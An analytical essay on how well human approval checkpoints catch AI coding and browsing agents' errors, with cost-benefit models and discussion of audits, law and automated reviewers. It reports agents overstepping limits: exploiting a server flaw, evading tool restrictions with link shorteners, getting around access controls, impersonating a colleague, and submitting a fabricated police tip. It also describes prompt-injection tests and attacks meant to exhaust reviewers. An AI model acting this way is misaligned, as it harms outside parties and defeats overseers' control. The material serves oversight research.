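Public reports of damage show how often people switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. Human review was a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. (Six reports involved both.)

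There was no review in the 80 cases, so a clearer prompt could have helped only if it had persuaded the user to leave prompts on. According to the study, people switch prompts off because there are so many. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and people stopped 13.6% of them wherever prompts were on, human approval would stop only about 10% overall.

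Most of the reports come from GitHub, where users report problems with software. Like other collections of incidents, they therefore leave out most of the errors that people caught. People may also be more likely to report a wiped disk than a lost paragraph. Where the outcome was known, the harm could not be fully undone in 40% of cases and took considerable effort to repair in another 29%.

### When reviewing is the main task

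People did much better in two experiments that asked them to concentrate on approving or refusing an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked about 60% of these seven.

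Some of the other 40% were hardly errors. In one case, the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of this group agreed, as many travellers would. They blocked the other six 68% of the time.

For a second group, a model approved eight of the requested actions and left the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 54% of the seven, so cutting prompts nearly in half didn't make people better at refusing. But the session lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to show whether fewer prompts would prevent fatigue over a working day.

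A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action and blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. Four fifths of their rules told the assistant to ask each time, and they approved two thirds of its requests to take such actions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps people catch unsafe requests. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse. Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

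| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Sound requests stopped | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the steps behind it | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

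This is close to a direct test of whether reviewers catch more errors when they can see the consequences. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last screen only reorganised those facts, and its effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

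The better screens also led people to refuse more safe requests. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, a reviewer who performed as people did with the last screen would stop about 190 safe requests for every unsafe one. Few developers would tolerate that for long, and they would probably start refusing fewer requests, which would lower their catch rate.

In both experiments, people who approved requests one by one caught between 45% and 76% of the bad actions, compared with 13.6% among Anthropic's testers. Bad actions were far more common in the experiments, at 39% and 50% of the total, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Radiologists reading mammograms missed 12% of cancers when cancers were common and 30% when they were rare, a much smaller change. Another likely reason is that participants in the experiments only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers, like most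 developers, were trying to get a coding task done and the prompts interrupted them.

### Reviewing finished work

A person who waits until the agent has finished can examine its output and is interrupted less often. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the required checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

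One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The 71 tasks with a silent defect and a usable result ended as follows:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
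| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants noticed 45% of the defects and fixed 39%. The 45% is closer to a catch rate, since a reviewer can reject code without knowing how to repair it. In 79% of the tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how confident they are is therefore a poor way to find the cases that need a second review.

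Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They probably spent some of the extra time making the fix, so working more slowly may not have caused all the additional catches.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. A visible failure may also help, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a sound task came in between. This evidence is weak because those 11 results came from only six people.

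The average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the share that people fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Four of every six tasks contained a silent or obvious defect. People whose agents usually get things right would have less reason to look for defects than the participants did.

### Does rejecting more plans mean closer scrutiny?

Claude Code users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions. Much of this difference could arise because a plan covers many actions. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each action, and one objection were enough to reject the plan, the user would reject 26% of ten-action plans (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and 39% of 16-action plans.

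People also reject harmless plans that aren't what they wanted. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites another coding system in which engineers approved 82% of plans, compared with 61% for Claude Code users. The tools, plans and users all differ, so this doesn't show that Claude Code's users are stricter.

Interviews suggest that people often don't study plans closely. Six of the ten software practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result. One later calculated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes.

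Even careful readers can miss a problem if spotting it requires information that isn't in the plan. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a network connection, but a company rule that was hard to find in another team's internal documentation made that connection impossible.

A plan review also catches only errors that are in the plan, and agents often depart from their plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers, some of whom treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its work. These developers rarely watched agents at work, so they could easily miss a departure as it happened. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company, so their habits may not be typical.

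People who review both an agent's plan and its result may check each less carefully because they also check the other. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely looked at the code because they had already seen the plan. Both habits are reasonable ways to save time, but in each case the company gets at most one careful review, even if it counts two.

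### Single actions, plans or finished work?

None of these experiments planted the same error in a plan, a single action and a finished piece of work, so we can't tell from the catch rates which kind of review works best. The errors behind the 45% catch rate for silent defects and the 13.6% rate for dangerous commands differed in type, in how common they were and in how long people had to find them.

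The kind of error can still show where a person could notice it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a report of an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". In a shell command, an unquoted ~ stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the whole directory instead. The plan to delete one unwanted file would have looked sound. A permission prompt would have shown the faulty command, but only an attentive reader who knew what ~ means would have stopped it. Anyone checking the finished work would have recognised the mistake, but the files were already gone by then.

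If the agent had instead misunderstood which file the user wanted to delete, the user could have caught the error most easily in a plan that named the file. Reviewing a plan is most useful for catching mistakes about the goal, while reviewing finished work is most useful for catching mistakes in carrying it out, if the user can still undo them.

The same study proposes a way to make more of an agent's finished work reversible. Its experimental file system holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user sees a list of them and accepts them. In a test with 11 tasks that had hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. A person could have rejected those changes, but the test did not measure how often people would.

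Holding back an agent's changes can't undo a leak once the agent has read a password. The file system therefore still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Each prompt shows the file and the requested action, so the user doesn't have to work them out from a command.

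## What does a checkpoint do besides catching errors?

A checkpoint that catches few errors can still be worth keeping. It may make people behave better because they know someone might check their work, keep one person from acting alone, bring a patient to a doctor, or establish who is responsible for the result. These benefits need testing as much as catch rates do, because anyone defending a useless checkpoint can claim them too.

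### Deterrence

A reviewer can deter fraud even with a catch rate that would be poor for honest mistakes. If a clerk who thinks only about money could steal $5,000 by padding an invoice, but would lose a job worth $100,000 if caught, the clerk will stay honest when the chance of being caught is above about 5%. A reviewer who notices one padded invoice in ten would therefore deter this clerk. Deterrence depends on the chance the clerk expects, so a reviewer known to approve everything unread provides none.

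*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether expecting an audit deters corruption in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit. After the programme had awarded the funds, but before building began, 283 randomly selected villages learned that government auditors would certainly come. Criminal charges were unlikely, but the auditors would present their findings at a public village meeting.

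To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They surveyed local prices and wages to work out the road's actual cost, then compared it with the village's accounts. About 27.7% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, and 19.2% in villages that expected one.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The drop of 8.5 percentage points narrowly misses the usual level of statistical significance. When Olken compared villages only within the same district and programme year, the drop was 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. But when he included culverts and other small works built alongside the roads, the same comparison showed a statistically significant drop of nine points.

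The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Auditors had visited some villages during construction, but the effect there did not differ significantly from the effect in villages they had not yet visited. This suggests that the threat of an audit, rather than corrections the auditors ordered, reduced the theft.

Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468, even though the auditors seldom caught a thief. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, and hardly ever evidence that could support a prosecution. Counting only proven thefts would therefore miss most of the audits' benefit. Theft fell most where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

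The road programme also had a recurring checkpoint. It paid out the money in three instalments, and an open village meeting had to approve the building team's accounts before the second and third. A later meeting closed the accounts. Across all these meetings, a problem that might involve corruption came up at only about 7%, and the village took serious action at 3%. In some villages, Olken had hundreds of invitations sent out, which raised attendance by about 40% but barely changed total missing spending. Missing wages did fall, perhaps because the workers who came were defending their own pay. Every village held the meetings, so the trial can't show how much money would have disappeared without them.

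Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) built on the same experiment in a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that inviting villagers did substantially reduce missing spending where no audit was planned, but the effect vanished where villagers could leave the job to auditors. A company that tests a checkpoint only alongside a stronger safeguard may therefore conclude that the checkpoint is useless, when people have just stopped putting effort into it.

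The audits may also have shifted some of the misconduct into hiring for the construction jobs, which auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road in audited villages. Officials may have wanted workers they could trust, but Olken found some signs of favouritism, such as relatives of village officials getting more of the better-paid jobs.

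### Can a checkpoint deter an AI agent?

A developer who hands over a coding agent's work may read it more carefully if a colleague will see it next. This familiar kind of deterrence doesn't apply to the agent, which has no job to lose and often starts a new session with no memory of what a reviewer rejected last week.

A checkpoint could still affect the agent. A company could tell the agent that a person will inspect every action, which might make it take more care. The company could also penalise rejected actions during training. The agent might then learn to avoid harmful actions, or only those that reviewers notice. The Indonesian officials may have adapted in a similar way, by giving jobs to relatives instead of padding accounts.

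A company could test the effect of the instructions by telling the agent, in a random half of its sessions, that a person will review everything, and then examining the work from both halves equally closely. It should also check actions that reviewers don't normally see, in case the agent does harm there instead. Users shouldn't know which sessions are which, or they might change their own behaviour. If the agent keeps no memory between sessions, the company can assign each session separately, which is much cheaper than assigning whole teams of people for months.

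Even if deterrence works, it doesn't require a person to approve every item in advance. The final audits in Indonesia took place after the villages had built their roads. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might have achieved most of the benefit. A company could announce that it will inspect a random tenth of finished work, which would deter carelessness without making anyone wait.

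### Separation of duties

A payroll engineer could add a line of code that moves a few cents from every salary into a private account. If the engineer can also approve and release the change, only honesty or a later audit prevents the theft. Many companies therefore have to separate these duties. As DORA describes the rule, someone other than the author must approve a change so that no individual has "end-to-end control".

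Suppose one engineer in 500 would steal if given the chance. If the software picks the approver at random, the chance that both engineers would steal is one in 250,000. But an honest approver can also let a theft through by missing the malicious line of code. If honest approvers notice half of such lines, requiring approval stops about half of the attempts and probably discourages some others. If they approve everything unread, the thief doesn't need an accomplice, and the checkpoint only records who approved the change. A checkpoint that separates duties can therefore serve its purpose even if it catches few ordinary bugs, but not if it catches no fraud.

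This argument supports requiring a second person, but not a change advisory board. The board mainly sees a written request, and a thief won't describe the theft in it. A colleague who reads the code has a better chance of finding the extra line. A board of outsiders does help prevent two friends on a small team from agreeing to approve each other's changes, but a company can get the same protection by drawing the reviewer from another team.

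When a developer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, only one person has been involved, so someone else still needs to approve the change. An automated reviewer can check the change again, but it doesn't separate duties if the developer can edit its instructions or switch it off.

To test the separation, a company can ask an authorised tester to try to release a harmless change using one employee's account. Each route that works is a gap, such as an emergency procedure that skips approval. The company can also search its records for changes that their own authors approved, and for pairs of colleagues who approve each other's work within seconds.

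### A renewal as a reason to see the doctor

Doctors sometimes rely on a prescription's expiry date to bring patients in. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* warns that automated renewals could remove an occasion for preventive care and check-ups on other problems. Someone who comes in to renew a cholesterol drug might learn that they have high blood pressure. The catch rate for the renewal would not include this benefit, because nothing was wrong with the prescription.

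Contraceptive pills offer a rough test of whether requiring a prescription leads women to get other preventive care. Women living in El Paso, Texas, could get pills from a local clinic or buy them without a prescription in Mexico. Researchers interviewed about 500 women from each group over nine months. *Reproductive health preventive screening among clinic vs. over-the-counter oral contraceptive users* (2012) reports that more than 88% of each group had had a Pap smear, which screens for cervical cancer, within three years, though screening was somewhat more common among clinic users. Most women who bought pills in Mexico therefore got this screening without needing a prescription to prompt it. The figures for other examinations are less informative because they count any examination a woman had ever had, perhaps long before she started buying pills in Mexico.

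The clinics may also have caught some errors. In *Contraindications to combined oral contraceptives among over-the-counter compared with prescription users*, Grossman, White and colleagues found that women who bought their pills in Mexico had about 1.6 times higher odds than prescription users of having a condition that can make the pill unsafe.

Potter, McKinnon and colleagues (2011), in *Continuation of prescribed compared with over-the-counter oral contraceptives*, found that clinic users stopped taking the pill at 1.6 times the rate of pharmacy buyers. The difference was confined to clinic users who received five packs or fewer at a time, so the inconvenience of frequent renewals is a plausible cause. But the women chose where to get their pills, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

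*Medication and health-related outcomes by prescription lengths* (Thin, Luksameesate and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies, most of them observational, and confirmed the link between longer prescriptions and more reliable use of other long-term drugs. Patients with longer prescriptions also tended to see clinicians less often. In one study, 13.7% of patients with 90-day supplies of antidepressants had another consultation, compared with 24.9% of those with shorter supplies. Missing a visit is a loss if it would have revealed a dangerous side effect, but a visit whose only purpose is a new prescription mostly wastes the patient's time. Opioids for acute pain are a clear exception to the case for long prescriptions, since longer ones were associated with more overdoses.

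Going without some drugs can be fatal. Kevin Houdeshell, an insulin-dependent man in Ohio, died around the start of 2014 after his prescription expired. He had gone nine days without insulin, according to Insulin Nation's *Death By Expired Insulin Prescription*. WKMS's *Should Kentucky Lawmakers Let Pharmacists Dispense Emergency Insulin* reports that a pharmacist had called his doctor about a refill and got no reply. Ohio then let pharmacists dispense emergency supplies without renewed authorisation from the doctor, and Pharmacy Times' *Kevin's Law Makes 72-Hour Supply of More Medication Available to Patients* reports similar laws in 17 other states.

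Suppose 1,000 patients have to come in to renew a prescription and 1% of them miss some treatment as a result, at an average cost of $1,000 each. The requirement would make up for this $10,000 loss if it brought in 50 patients who would otherwise have stayed away and each gained $200 worth of care. It would have to bring in far more if the drug were insulin, because missing doses would be more harmful. But a clinic can renew the prescription and separately invite the patient to an appointment, without making one depend on the other.

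A clinic could randomly assign patients with stable conditions either to a required visit before renewal or to automatic renewal with an invitation to visit. Over a year, it would compare the two groups' days without the drug, visits and health problems found. If the invitation brings in nearly as many patients as the requirement, the clinic has little reason to require a visit before renewing the drug.

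### Responsibility and blame

A patient harmed by a wrong prescription can normally hold the doctor who signed it responsible, but a patient harmed by an AI renewal is in a weaker position. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, although the company says it has a malpractice policy for the AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet settled whether such a company carries the doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody had brought the question to them. A physician's signature can therefore be valuable to patients even if the physician rarely finds an error. It may also help the physician resist pressure to approve a bad decision, because the physician will have to answer for it.

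However, the person who signs may have had little control over the result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, except that they absorb blame and protect the technology and the company behind it instead of a driver. In one of its cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took much of the blame for failing to notice an open valve. A light on their control panel had suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

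A developer is in a similar position when approving `python3 setup.py` without being able to see what the script does. The Cigna doctors who signed denials in bulk were too, except that they could see how little they were checking. Public Citizen raises the same concern about medical AI, where clinicians remain liable while companies try to avoid liability through their contracts.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring it can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and helping both the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. For example, if a welfare office's fraud detector wrongly flags thousands of families, the office can reply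 that a caseworker approves every case. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly questions the assumption in recent US policy that accountability will survive as long as a person reviews the output.

One reply is that these objections count against sham oversight, which a company can fix. It can give reviewers enough time, show them the relevant facts and protect them when they refuse approval. It can also accept responsibility: if a manager expects 50 approvals an hour, the company should answer for the errors that this pace lets through. This reply is sound, but a company can't rely on it while leaving the pace unchanged.

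Another reply is that removing the reviewer doesn't shift responsibility to the company. If Utah dropped the physician and the courts upheld Doctronic's disclaimer, a harmed patient could have nobody to hold responsible. This is a good reason to settle the company's liability before removing the physician, but a weaker reason to keep a physician who can't influence the result, since a rule that made the company liable would protect patients better.

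A defender of oversight rules can also answer Green that many agencies would use the algorithm anyway, so a weak check may be better than none. That depends on how often the promise of human review persuades agencies to adopt an algorithm they would otherwise reject. Researchers could describe the same flawed algorithm to two random groups of officials, promise human review to only one group, and compare how many in each would adopt it. If the promise makes adoption much more likely and the review doesn't make errors much rarer, Green's objection is right.

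An organisation can test whether responsibility at a checkpoint is real by reviewing its past incidents. For each one, it can ask whether the approver had the information and time to see the problem, whether earlier refusals had led to trouble with a manager, and whether the injured person received compensation. It can also tell a randomly chosen group of reviewers that their names will appear on the approval, then compare how many deliberately planted errors they and the other reviewers stop.

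### What the law requires

A company may have to keep a human checkpoint because the law demands one, whatever its catch rate. Three sets of rules matter most in the EU and the UK:

| Rule | What it asks of human involvement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, override them and stop them | Adopted, but not yet applicable |
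| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), article 22 | Limits significant decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing | Applicable since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Lets people contest significant automated decisions and obtain human intervention | Applicable since February 2026 |

Article 14 mainly binds the companies that develop high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They must design these systems to help overseers understand the systems' limits and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

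These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws has until August 2028.

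Article 22 of the GDPR permits solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Companies that rely on a contract or consent must offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Under European regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, so a token reviewer doesn't count. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't safely avoid article 22 by having an employee simply follow the score.

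The UK rules are looser and let organisations fully automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and offer the safeguards in the table. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, still face stricter limits. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so approval without real review doesn't change its legal status here either.

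None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate or explicitly requires anyone to measure one. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires effective oversight and makes developers document their assessment of the oversight measures a system needs. A test with seeded errors would be strong evidence of effectiveness, but a developer could instead describe its training materials, warning screens and stop button. Under the GDPR and the UK rules, organisations must be able to show that they comply. Records showing that reviewers sometimes overrule the system would help with that, even if nobody knew whether they overruled it in the right cases.

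Green proposes a stricter rule for governments. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. For an AI system that screens benefit claims, the agency could plant wrong decisions among real ones and publish how many the caseworkers corrected. The rule would not affect most permission prompts in coding agents. The EU and UK laws don't generally require those prompts either, so a company that keeps them for routine software work usually does so by choice.

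## Where can an AI agent act alone, and where should approval stay?

An agent can reasonably act alone where a human review costs more than the harm it would prevent. The formula for the value of a review shows where this is likely, once someone has estimated how often each class of action goes wrong and how much a bad one costs. The table applies the formula to an online shop, using invented numbers. Each review costs 50 cents, for 30 seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour. For simplicity, the table leaves out false alarms and any safeguard that would undo the harm later.

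| Action | Base rate of harm | Loss if harmful | Average loss per action | Catch rate at which a review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a project file | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.1 cents | None |
| Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | 1 cent | None |
| Writing to a customer | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $2 | 25% |
| Paying a supplier | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 | 10% |
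| Deleting live data | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 | 1% |

If the shop's staff catch 13.6% of harmful edits, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands, each approval prompt prevents about a tenth of a cent in losses on average (0.00001 × 0.136 × $1,000). The review costs about 370 times as much. Even someone who caught every harmful edit would prevent an average of only one cent in losses per review, so training or a better screen couldn't make this prompt worthwhile.

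Because deleting live data can cause such large losses, even a much worse reviewer is worth paying for. At a catch rate of 5%, roughly what the testers managed after 50 prompts, a review prevents an average of $2.50 in losses (0.001 × 0.05 × $50,000), five times its cost.

But that check still leaves $47.50 of the $50 average loss. If a backup cut the loss from a bad deletion to $500, the average loss would fall to 50 cents per deletion, and approval would no longer be worth its cost. A company that finds a weak approval prompt worthwhile should first try to make the action less dangerous.

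An action's class depends on its effect, not the tool's name. Editing a file is an outward action if the website publishes the file automatically. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Renaming an account is easy to undo, but this change affected a shared system and could have misled everyone who used it.

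Being able to undo an action is also only a partial safeguard. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake. They also cite research showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments.

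### Attention as a budget

The table treats each prompt separately, but the same person may have to answer all of them. Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a day: 900 reads, 90 edits, five messages to customers, three payments and two deletions of live data. Without review, these actions would cause an average loss of about $127 a day, $125 of it from the ten messages, payments and deletions.

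If the agent asks about all 1,000 actions, answering takes more than eight hours, and the person might catch 5% of the harmful ones. If it asks only about the ten riskiest, the person might catch 17%, as the testers did early in a session. Adding the other 990 prompts would cost $495 in time and reduce the losses prevented on those ten from about $21 to about $6.

More generally, the value of adding one prompt is

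p × d × L − c − Δ × H,

where H is the total average loss at stake in the other prompts, and Δ is how far the extra prompt lowers the catch rate on them. In the example, Δ × H is about 1.5 cents per prompt. That is small compared with 50 cents of someone's time, but about 30 times the loss that a tired reviewer prevents by checking an edit. A user who clicks "yes" in half a second makes the time almost free, but may still pay less attention to the next prompt.

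The size of Δ is uncertain because the testers' 17% and 5% come from different people, and Yan's short experiment found no gain from fewer prompts. Researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attacks designed to use up a reviewer's attention, causing approval fatigue, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that companies set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. The warning signs the report would track include the time spent per approval, the share of requests that reviewers override and the share of seeded errors they catch. Only the last measures how often reviewers catch errors. Companies could also seed errors on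 busy and quiet days to find out what load is sustainable, which is otherwise a guess.

### The arrangements in use

The next table applies four arrangements to the shop's 1,000 daily actions. It assumes that an automated reviewer stops 89% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, and that a person then stops 5.2% of those the reviewer misses.

| Arrangement | Human reviews per day | Cost of reviews | Losses prevented per day |
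|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 1,000 | $500 | $6 |
| Approval of messages, payments and deletions only | 10 | $5 | $21 |
| Automated reviewer alone | 0 | $0 | $112.90 |
| Automated reviewer, then approval of messages, payments and deletions | 10 | $5 | $113.60 |

The automated reviewer's advantage is probably overstated, because the 89% comes from clearly dangerous commands. A wrongly worded message to a customer may be much harder to recognise. But even if the reviewer caught only a fifth of harmful actions, it would still prevent more of them than the ten approvals would.

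People who are asked to approve every action often turn off some or all of the checks. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with approval only for the actions that impatient employees haven't exempted.

The table leaves out plan approval because nobody has measured its catch rate. A reviewer can correct a misunderstood goal when approving a plan, but a plan to "remove outdated customer records" may not list the records, so the deletion still needs its own check.

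Claude Code's auto mode combines an automated reviewer with fixed prohibitions and a fallback to the user. The reviewer should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user then sees requests from a session that has already gone wrong, so harmful ones should be more common and easier to take seriously. But a user who has just seen three actions blocked may be impatient to approve the fourth.

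Anthropic gives examples of actions the reviewer has stopped within the company. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack the agent. None of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode.

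That result is weak evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the same models ran without it. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, too few to estimate how many more attacks the reviewer catches. The attacks also came from only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, so by the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of new scenarios.

Other platforms mix these arrangements. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a company ask the user to approve or reject a proposed action, or hand the action back so that a person can change its details before it runs. Singapore's government framework for AI agents calls for approval of high-stakes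 actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has singled out.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some users of auto mode who set similar limits. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs all his coding in auto mode but checks Claude's reviews of other people's code before they go out. The company's engineers also forbid commands that delete a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action on live infrastructure by hand.

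Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, and they show where people keep approval but not whether those approvals catch errors. Gusto found that the automated reviewer had denied something in about 10% of sessions, which Vorwerck calls evidence that the reviewer is useful. But nobody reports how many of the denied actions were harmful.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In the shop example, ten daily approvals after the automated reviewer cost $5 and prevent only about 70 cents in losses. The person would have to stop 36% of the harmful actions the reviewer missed for the approvals to cover their cost, or 9% if the shop kept approval only for the two deletions. Both rates are above the testers' 5.2%, but an engineer who knows the database and has set aside time to check a deletion could plausibly reach 9%. Anthropic's advice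 is therefore reasonable for a few dangerous actions, but requiring approval for every message the agent sends would be hard to justify.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Its paper *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms and got around restrictions on data behind a fee or an access token. They also used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

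In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the page's form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

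The test's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions protects only against those its author thought of. A rule that nothing may leave the test without approval would have covered the form and any other unforeseen outward action.

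A person who read the tip might well have noticed that the model had invented it. But a test that visits pages automatically could produce many harmless forms, and the person approving them would probably stop reading them. Blocking all submissions, or using saved copies of the pages, would have prevented the false tip without anyone having to review the forms. Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

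The case also shows that L should include losses to people outside the company that runs the agent. A false tip does the company almost no harm, but it could waste days of detectives' work and give a grieving family false hope. If L includes only the company's losses, it can be too low for an outward action.

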